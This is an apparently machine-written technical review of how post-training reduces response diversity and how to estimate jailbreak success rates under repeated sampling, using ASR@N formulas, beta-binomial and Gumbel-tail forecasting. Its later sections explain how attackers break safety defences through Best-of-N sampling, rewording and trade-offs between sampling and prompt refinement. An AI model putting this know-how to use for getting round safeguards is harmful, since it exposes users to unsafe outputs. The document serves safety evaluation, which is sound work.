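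Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training, also makes responses less diverse. It trains a model to reproduce example responses and does not reward other good answers to the same prompt. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on a standard set of instructions. On one set of open-ended prompts, its Self-BLEU rose from 12.7 to 44.5 out of 100, which means its responses shared far more wording. A judge model's quality rating also rose, from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5.

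### Where the diversity is lost

According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that RLHF made responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to find which stage of training is responsible. They used Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and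 removed any reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's distance.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to the training data because the same method had such different effects in Think and Instruct. Two teachers that respond in similar ways would give a model little variety to learn. However, Instruct's training started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. That model had already lost 62% of its variety, and Instruct regained some of it, ending with a 38% loss. An experiment that changed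 only the number of teachers would be more convincing.

The responses lost diversity mainly in meaning. The average Vendi score for 16 responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 across the tasks. In story writing, Think's stories became more similar, with mean embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even though their vocabulary widened, with length-corrected Distinct-n rising from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model still preferred them to the pre-trained model's stories more than 97% of the time.

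Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the decline in diversity remained on mathematics problems, but less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests. Similarly, a fall in diversity on harmful prompts may mean only that the model gives fewer unsafe answers.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by up to 32% on the harder tasks, and diversity did not recover. They conclude that changes at inference alone cannot solve the problem. But turning off reasoning is only one such change, and others have a large effect.

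The chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around a prompt to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, can make a model's responses less diverse. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared responses with and without the template in five small open models on nine tasks. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, removing the template raised the mean embedding distance for Llama 3 8B from 0.19 to 0.38. Nearly all of the 1,024 news items the model wrote with the template were about science, but without it the items also covered sport, health and politics.

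Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only slightly, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. Yun and colleagues suggest that anything resembling a conversation triggers the habits learned in post-training. However, a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned with the template solved 39% of a set of mathematics problems with it and 24% without it. A reward model also gave higher scores to the answers written with the template, so some of the extra diversity without it probably came from worse responses.

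### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argued that each language model repeats itself and that different models converge on the same answers. Its best-known figure plots 50 responses from each of 25 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". *Artificial Hivemind* described just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

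The paper also used open-ended requests from real conversations. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. To compare models, the researchers pooled 1,250 responses to a prompt, again 50 from each of 25 models, and selected the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if each model had answered in its own way.

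Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and reanalysed the responses of 43 models from the original project. They found more than two groups in both sets. A language model labelled what each response compared time to. In the new responses, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In the original ones, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% weaving. The rest contained many rarer comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which made it an unusually favourable choice for showing similarity.

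This correction doesn't make the models look much more original, because one dominant idea is even less varied than two. The effective number of comparisons in the new responses was 6.2, but some models had answered with a list of metaphors. For the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, the effective number was about 1.9, the same as in the example of ten responses divided 8, 1 and 1.

In their re-evaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues also question what counts as high similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and their median similarity is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between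 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. In the original paper, at least 61% of all pairs of responses to the same prompt were above 0.8. That share is still two to three times as large, but the excess is far smaller than the original baseline suggested.

The finding that each model repeats itself holds up as a measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within models, in line with the original result, although they dispute that such a figure shows a collapse of ideas. The evidence that models converge with each other is weaker. If all the models were interchangeable, 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. The observed number was eight, which lies between complete separation and complete mixing. *Artificial Hivemind* does not estimate what 25 varied writers would produce.

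It has no human comparison either. People too might choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Zhang and colleagues did collect human answers, with eight of them answering 100 prompts themselves. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before. But the eight knew what the benchmark was for, and the comparison was between answers from several people and repeated responses from a single model. The result suggests that asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several people. It does not show whether different models resemble each other more than different people do.

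### What can be recovered when the model answers

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. They define validity as the probability that a response is acceptable, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable responses divided by the total number that exist. They argue that sampler settings usually improve one at the expense of the other.

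The first is order, meaning whether the model ranks acceptable tokens above unacceptable ones. Truncation rules such as top-p and top-k work well only if it does. To test this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took the possible next tokens at a point in a text, completed the text greedily after each one, and had a judge model rate the results. They found good and bad tokens mixed together far down the ranking, so any cut-off excludes some good tokens or admits some bad ones.

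The losses compound over a response. If a rule keeps 80% of the acceptable options at each of ten positions, only about 11% of the acceptable responses are still possible.

The second reason is the shape of the probability distribution. Even if the model ranks all the acceptable tokens first, it may give nearly all the probability to a few of them. Raising the temperature spreads the probability out, but much of it goes to the many nonsensical tokens ranked lower. For a simplified distribution in which each token is a fixed factor less likely than the one before, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that diversity must fall exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice. As the required validity approaches 100%, the maximum share of the possible diversity that temperature alone can recover approaches one half for each such position, so with three positions it could recover at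 most about an eighth.

When asked to name a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the acceptable tokens first at each step. A sampling rule given the number of acceptable tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, achieved full validity and full diversity. Ordinary rules cut off the ranked list in the wrong place. The unsafe continuations that Lin and colleagues found just below the refusals are a comparable case.

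For open-ended prompts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for the best settings of each truncation rule that kept validity at 80% or more. Top-k reached an embedding diversity of 0.33 and min-p reached 0.29, while top-p reached 0.25, the same as sampling without truncation. A filter that allowed only tokens judged acceptable, applied only to the first two tokens of the continuation, reached 0.40. The scores had spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of top-k, min-p and top-p is uncertain.

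Researchers dispute whether min-p increases diversity. Its developers cited ratings by human judges as evidence that it does. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), which has the same lead author as the Hivemind re-evaluation, reanalysed those ratings and found that the original analysis had omitted a third of them. With all the ratings included, min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between the two. The developers then ran a second human study and interpreted it as confirming their claim, but the reanalysis found no advantage there either. Even if min-p doesn't increase diversity, it can still help keep text readable at high temperatures.

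This dispute affects *Artificial Hivemind*'s conclusion that better solutions would have to come from training. The paper reached that conclusion after finding that responses remained very similar under min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler, especially one with no proven benefit, shows little about other methods. They tested rewordings of the prompt on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 responses for every combination. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another asked it to think of the metaphor most language models would choose and then do something different.

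All five rewordings made the responses more varied on most embedding measures. The poet version nearly tripled the effective number of dimensions the pooled responses spread over, from 44 to 120. When a language model labelled the ideas, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the classifiable responses to the plain prompt and about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and about twice as many responses could not be classified. The rewordings clearly made the most common idea less common, but they may not have produced more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the quality of the responses changed.

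Asking models directly for variety has had mixed results. Yun and colleagues tested a small Llama model and found that asking for creativity within the chat template made travel recommendations more diverse than they were without a template. It made almost no difference to the diversity of stories, and book recommendations became much less diverse.

Zhang and colleagues got more varied responses by keeping the model's previous answers in the conversation and asking for a different one each time. Verbalized sampling prompts the model for several answers in a single reply, each with a probability. In the metaphor experiment, 26 of the 37 things to which the models compared time appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors, which suggests why lists might help. Testers can't treat answers produced in these ways as independent samples, because each answer can depend on the ones before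 it. The stated probabilities are also generated text, so they need not match how often the model would give each answer if asked for only one.

Prompts may not be able to recover everything that training has suppressed. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned three models towards one side of disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. As training continued, the models increasingly chose that side by default and became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on this recognition task restored much of the ability without greatly changing the default. Ordinary models have probably lost less, because the training in this study was deliberately one-sided. Still, an instruction to answer differently works only if the model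 can identify a different answer.

### From harmless prompts to harmful ones

Nearly all the evidence on diversity comes from harmless prompts, such as requests for stories, metaphors and solutions to mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier to remove inappropriate requests from the real conversations they sampled. A safety tester needs to know whether a model that varies a lot on such prompts also varies a lot on harmful ones.

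Karouzos and colleagues found that a model with low diversity on one of their 15 tasks tended to have low diversity on the others. None of the tasks tested refusals, though, and the formula for the post-training optimum suggests that refusals could be an exception to this pattern. In the formula, the probabilities of the possible answers to a prompt depend on the differences between their rewards. Two good stories may have nearly equal rewards, while the rewards for a refusal and a dangerous answer should be far apart. A model can therefore write varied stories and still refuse dangerous requests almost every time.

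Klypa and Cherednichenko tested part of the connection by designing a training objective that gives more weight to rare patterns in the examples and discourages overconfidence. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it lowered Self-BLEU on the set of open-ended prompts from 44.9 to 24.1 for Qwen 3 8B and from 46.6 to 21.8 for Phi-4 14B, so the responses shared much less wording. Both models already had safety training, and their average attack success rate on a set of malicious instructions did not increase.

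That is reassuring for developers who want more varied models, but it covers only two models with safety training. A success rate also can't show whether the unsafe answers themselves became more varied. Measuring diversity on metaphors or stories is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring it on the harmful prompts.

Even on those prompts, a single score for all the responses mostly reflects the refusals. The set of 99 refusals and one unsafe answer would still have an effective number of 1.06 if the unsafe answer were a harmless reply that wasn't a refusal. A tester who wants to count a model's failure modes should first use a grader to pick out the unsafe responses and then count the classes among them.

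## Repeated sampling: how observed failures grow with the number of attempts

Let p be the probability that one response to a given prompt is unsafe. If the attempts are independent, all N responses are safe with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one unsafe response is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of seeing at least one unsafe response at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe response, the chance of seeing at least one is 9.6% after ten attempts. Growth then slows, because each further attempt removes only 1% of the remaining chance that every response has been safe. The chance of seeing at least one unsafe response is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

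### Why the average failure rate is not enough

ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all prompts in a test set. It depends on how failures are spread across prompts, because a prompt that fails in half of its attempts and one that fails in 5% will both almost certainly fail at least once in 100 attempts, and each counts once. The table shows three invented test sets in which 1% of single attempts fail. In the last column, half of the prompts have failure rates below about 0.1% and a few have much higher rates.

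| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | A tenth of prompts at 10%, the rest at 0 | Widely spread rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 71% |

The middle column never rises above 10%, however many samples are drawn, because the other 90% of prompts never fail. A tester who knows only the 1% rate cannot tell which column applies.

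The difference between the sets matters to someone who wants an answer to one particular request and asks 100 times, because the chances in the table then apply. If 100 people each send one randomly chosen prompt instead, the chance that at least one of them gets an unsafe answer is 63% for all three sets, since it depends only on the average rate.

The same effect appears in *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested two ways of protecting Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A self-check, in which the model assesses the request in the same reply that answers it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate filter stopped 95.6%. With 100 attempts per request, 12 of 100 requests got past the self-check at least once and 10 got past the filter. If the failures had been spread evenly over the requests, about 18 would have got past the self-check and 99 past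 the filter. The filter let through over 20 times as many attempts as the self-check, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a researcher can raise the ASR@N of any jailbreak just by sampling more. A comparison between two attacks or two models therefore needs to use the same N for both, and even then the ranking may change at a different N.

### Calculating ASR@N from stored responses

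Suppose a tester has stored M responses to a prompt, and k of them are unsafe. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N of these responses, and C(M − k, N) of those choices contain only safe ones. The chance that N randomly chosen responses include an unsafe one is therefore

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

If fewer than N of the stored responses are safe, the result is 1. Averaging over the prompts gives ASR@N for the test set.

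If two of 100 responses to a prompt are unsafe, its ASR@10 is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 19%. A simpler method puts the observed rate of 2% into the first formula and gets 18%. The gap widens as N grows. At N = 50, the exact estimator gives 75% and the simpler one 64%. Over many repeated tests, the exact estimator is correct on average, while the simpler one is too low on average, because underestimating a small p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

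The same counts show how soon a failure is likely to appear. In a random ordering, the k unsafe responses divide the M − k safe ones into k + 1 groups of equal expected size, and the first failure comes just after the first group. Its expected position is

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

For two failures in 100 stored responses, this is 101/3, so the tester can expect the first failure near attempt 34. If p is 2%, a tester who generates new responses will need 50 attempts on average, because a new series can run well past 100 attempts without a failure.

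The expected position can distinguish attacks with similar ASR@100. Zhang and colleagues compared two attacks that broke 95 and 89 of 100 requests within 100 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B without any defence. Across the three models in this test, one attack needed a median of less than two attempts and the other at least 11. However, the median excludes requests that the attack never broke, so an attack can have both a low median and a low ASR@N.

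These formulas treat every verdict as correct, but grader errors accumulate with N. In the 100-response test by Nguyen and colleagues, the strictest of the three graders found a success for 50% of the requests, while the other two found one for 80% and 100%. The exact estimator also requires at least N stored responses. For a prompt with no observed failures, it estimates a failure probability of zero at every N, though the true probability may be higher.

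### Where the power laws come from

Two papers from 2024 measured how success grows over many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues, studied mathematics and programming problems, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and colleagues, studied harmful requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, describe both sets of curves with the same equation:

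−log(average success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Once the average success rate is near 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of prompts without a success so far. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same number. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve it.

This power law seems to conflict with the formula for a single prompt, under which the chance of no success shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the individual curves for 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Each followed the exponential formula, so the power law had to come from averaging across prompts.

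After N attempts, nearly all prompts with p well above 1/N have failed and nearly all those with p well below 1/N have not, so the share without a failure is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the density of prompts near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b). When b is less than 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many prompts have a very small p. Each will eventually fail, but others with an even smaller p always remain, which slows the decline in the share without a failure.

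Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in N with exponent b appears if and only if the density near zero has this shape. For example, if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b is 1, so ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many prompts without a failure.

The explanation also accounts for an exception in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The success rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. No group of prompts had very low success rates per attempt, which would have slowed the average's growth. Whether a power law holds therefore depends on the set of prompts and the model.

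### Predicting large N from small samples

To predict ASR@1000 from 100 responses per prompt, a tester has to estimate how the true rates are distributed, including those of prompts that have not failed yet. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and when α is below 1 the distribution is concentrated near zero. Given p, the number of unsafe responses among n attempts follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Combining the two gives

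Pr(k unsafe in n) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The tester counts the unsafe responses for each prompt, and a program finds the α and β that make all the counts together most likely.

The last column of the first table uses α = 0.2 and β = 19.8. Under this model, a prompt with 100 safe responses and no unsafe ones still has an expected p of 0.2/120, or 0.17%. Its chance of at least one unsafe response in the next 1,000 attempts is about 36%. The simpler estimator gives zero for both figures.

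With α and β in hand, the expected share of prompts without a failure after N attempts is

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this is close to Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α). The beta distribution therefore produces a power law, and α is its exponent.

An older way to extrapolate is to plot the observed curve on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and some are more precise than others. Ordinary line fitting ignores both facts. The curve may also straighten only at a larger N than the tester reached, and some test sets don't follow a power law. They fit a beta-binomial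 model instead, and its predictions were much closer than those of earlier methods to the true curve, which they measured with 10,000 responses per problem.

One of those earlier methods came from the 2025 paper on power laws, which shares three authors with this one. It sorted the prompts into bins by their observed rates and fitted a beta distribution to the number of prompts in each bin. Binning exaggerated the share of prompts with very low rates. Fitting directly to each prompt's counts avoids this bias.

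Kazdan and colleagues also studied how to divide samples among prompts. A prompt that fails a quarter of the time will almost certainly fail within 100 attempts, so measuring its rate more precisely doesn't help estimate ASR@100. Their formula for the best allocation assumes that the tester already knows each prompt's failure rate p, and gives each prompt samples in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2N−1)). This is largest at p = 1/(2N), or 0.5% for N = 100. Since testers don't know p in advance, the practical version repeatedly samples whichever prompt looks hardest so far. It clearly beat equal allocation on some invented data, but the researchers could not isolate its benefit on their real test sets.

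### How accurate the predictions are

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a beta-binomial method on 159 harmful requests. They applied three automated attacks to two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1 and judged the responses with two graders, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. For each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then drew only 100 of those attempts per request, used them to predict ASR@1000, and repeated this five times.

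Their preferred formula starts from the ASR observed at n attempts and uses the fitted model only for the growth beyond it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of prompts have produced at least one failure after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. Starting from the observed rate reduces the error from a poorly fitting beta distribution, and the formula no longer depends on β.

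The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler estimator that uses each prompt's observed rate. With 200 attempts per prompt instead of 100, the error fell to 1.3 points. Testing fewer prompts raised it slightly, to 2.1 points with 80 prompts and 2.9 with 40. The error also grew when the team randomly varied the number of attempts per prompt while keeping the average the same. Kazdan and colleagues also allocate attempts unevenly, but they deliberately give the extra attempts to the hardest prompts.

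Most of the remaining error was in the unsafe direction, with predictions too low in nine of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, the prediction was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues found that the beta distribution fitted the data in nine of the 12 combinations, where the average error was 1.2 points. In the other three, including the worst case, the average error was 2.9 points. A poor fit can therefore give a tester some warning that a prediction is unreliable.

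The fitted parameters explain why the ranking of two attacks can change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the graders, an attack that adds machine-written text had a fitted single-attempt success rate of 27%, while an attack that alters the text at random had a rate of 15%. But the random attack's α was 0.37, more than twice the other attack's 0.16. The random attack overtook the other at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other.

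The formula Feng and colleagues give implies that risk rises slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it rises quickly. With α at 0.16, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken requests by only 31%. If 75% of requests are broken after 1,000 attempts each, reaching 95% would take roughly 20 million attempts per request, if the formula held that far. With α at 0.99, which they found for a third attack on the same model, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of unbroken requests by 90%.

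The experiment provides little evidence about models that are hard to break. Even the lowest true ASR@1000 was 72%, and the prediction extrapolated to only ten times as many attempts as the data covered. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models, and all the requests came from one benchmark.

A more basic problem is that a beta distribution contains no prompts with p exactly zero, so its ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows, however robust the model. In the invented test set where a tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the true ASR@1000 is 10%. A beta distribution with the same average and variance has α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 and predicts 37%. Applying the preferred formula to the observed 10% at 100 attempts still gives 29%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some prompts never fail, so ASR@N levels off below 100%. But 100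 attempts will almost always produce only safe responses whether p is zero or one in 100,000, so the estimated share of prompts that never fail depends largely on assumptions.

### Better prompts or more samples

An attacker with limited computing power can use it to improve the prompt or to draw more responses. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for five attacks that refine a prompt step by step, using 100 harmful requests and four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. At every step they stored the prompt and sampled responses to it at temperature 0.7, so they could later compare many ways of dividing the computation between the two.

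One refinement step took 35 to 392 times as much computation as generating one additional 256-token response. Yet the usual procedure uses nearly all its computation on refinement and then generates a single greedy response. Beyer and colleagues found that drawing 100 to 200 responses matched the harm elicited by this procedure with the least computation, in some cases about a hundredth of what the procedure used. For higher levels of harm, the best number of responses was close to 500, the most they tried, so the optimum may be higher. With equal computation, extra sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

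Most of the attacks hardly improved their prompts. When Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt at each step with the first one, they found that only one attack, and to a lesser extent a second, consistently produced more effective prompts. Much of the other attacks' success appeared to come from the extra attempts at each step.

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. The table shows success rates for the attack whose prompts improved most.

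| Model | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to return to refusal partway through an answer | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

With one response per request, Gemma 3 1B looks clearly safer than Llama 3.1 8B, but with 50 it looks less safe. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severe failures. The difference at 50 responses is only eight requests out of 100, so the reversal could be partly chance. The gap between the two specially protected models changes much more. They are almost equal with one response, but with 50 the retrained Llama 2 fails on nearly five times as many requests as the model with circuit breakers. If every request had a 2% chance of failure on each attempt, the model with circuit breakers would have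 failed on 64% of requests after 50 attempts. It failed on only 11%, so its failures must be concentrated on a few requests.

Without any attack, repeated sampling from Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one unsafe answer for 46% of the requests within 50 attempts and 65% within 1,000. This is a small increase for twenty times as many samples, as would be expected if many requests had a low chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt. These results suggest that sampling is an easy first step, but that a different prompt may work better for the remaining requests. The study used only models below 10 billion parameters, and the trade-off between drawing more samples and changing the prompt could differ for larger ones.

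Luo and Gowda sampled only one to five responses per prompt from four small models. Success rates rose with each extra response but gained less after about three, and they recommend three as a practical number. Their data cannot support that recommendation for rare failures. With three responses per prompt, they found 16 unsafe outputs from one model and four from another, and they identified unsafe outputs using simple rules rather than human reviewers.

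A curve can also flatten early and rise again much later. If 5% of the prompts in a test set failed 80% of the time and the other 95% failed once in 1,000 attempts, the ASR would be 4.1% with one response per prompt, 5.2% with three and 5.5% with five. A tester might reasonably stop there, but with 1,000 responses per prompt the ASR would be 65%.

### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that every attempt is a new draw with the same p. Sending a request again does not guarantee this.

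Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem in their own experiment. One of their attacks turns each request into a single fixed prompt, which they had sent 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The responses were genuine, but they differed only because of small numerical effects on the server, so the 100 attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. The exact estimator still described the stored responses, but not what someone could achieve by trying N times. The team reran the whole experiment with both attacks at temperature 1.

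A cache, which saves a reply and returns it when the same request arrives again, has a similar effect. If a service computes a new reply only for every tenth request, 100 attempts contain ten draws. For a prompt with p at 1%, the chance of seeing a failure is then 9.6% instead of 63%. Caching can also make the estimated failure rate too high. If one of the ten replies is unsafe, the tester records ten unsafe responses in 100, and the exact estimator gives an ASR@10 of 67%. A user who asks ten times in a row will see only one or two different replies, so the real ASR@10 is at most about 20%.

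Changing the prompt adds nothing if the system undoes the change. A filter might convert all text to lower case and remove extra spaces, so that a hundred variants with different capitals and spacing become one prompt. At temperature 0, they would count as one attempt. Testers should measure how many variants remain distinct. Zhang and colleagues built a similar step to collapse an attack's variants, but all 100 versions of each request remained distinct. Even distinct prompts do not always test a filter differently. Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of varying the requests, both with about 100 distinct versions per request. Paraphrases got past one filter on 26 fewer requests than random character changes did, and past another on 33 more. The results depended on whether the variation affected something the filter responds to.

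The formula still holds when the prompt varies randomly, provided each attempt uses a newly chosen variant; p is then the average failure rate over the variants. Consider a request with ten variants, one of which produces a failure 10% of the time while the others never do. Choosing a new variant for each of 100 attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Choosing one variant at the start and repeating it 100 times gives a 10% chance, by the same arithmetic as in the first two test sets. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, however, spreading the samples over successive prompts did only slightly better or worse than drawing them all from the last one.

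Attacks that learn from earlier replies need a different calculation because p changes between attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude these attacks from their model. An attack that improves over time can succeed sooner than we would estimate from its first attempts, and one that keeps returning to a failed idea can take longer.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a simple check, the distinct-response ratio. They count the different responses to each prompt, take the median over the prompts and divide it by N, the number of responses sampled per prompt. If all 100 responses to each prompt were identical, the ratio would be 0.01. In their main experiments it was between 0.97 and 1.00.

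A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove an error. A filter that blocks a request returns the same stock refusal every time, and a model may also refuse in identical words on independent draws. Those repeats are valid evidence that the request usually fails. A high ratio does not prove that the draws are independent, because server noise can change the wording even at temperature 0, as it did in Larsen's greedy test. The tester therefore still has to check the temperature, the seed and any caching directly. Calculating the ratio separately for refusals and for other responses can show where the repeats come from.

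## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A test that finds no failures still limits how common they can be. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which n independent samples would still all be safe 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 safe responses the bound is 0.3%, so a test with no failures is still compatible with 30,000 failures in ten million similar queries. A tester would need about three million safe responses to lower the bound to one in a million.

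The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the true rate is well below 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Differences between small rates matter for widely used models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, one failure per million messages would mean 2,500 failures a day.

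The bound applies to deployment only if the test queries are independent draws from the distribution of queries that users will send. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts do not count as 1,000 independent queries. If 3% of all prompts failed every time, a random set of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so the bound on the share of such prompts is 3%, not 0.3%. If the grader misses half of all unsafe responses, the bound doubles.

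Rewording a query can be enough to take it outside the range that the test covered. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

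### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Two queries that both got safe answers may have had very different chances of getting an unsafe one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour in question.

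The risk that a model gives harmful information can be measured in three ways. The one that takes the least compute is to choose a harmful sentence in advance and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which requires no sampling. The second uses only the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. The third is to sample many responses and count those that contain the key word anywhere. This estimate comes closest to the real risk, because a model can give the same information in many different sentences, but it takes much more compute.

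They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, then convert that score back into a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the largest scores would follow. Unlike the beta-binomial model, which extrapolates to more attempts at the same prompts, this method extrapolates to more prompts.

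Under this pattern, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. Between these two points, −log₁₀ p falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

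| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

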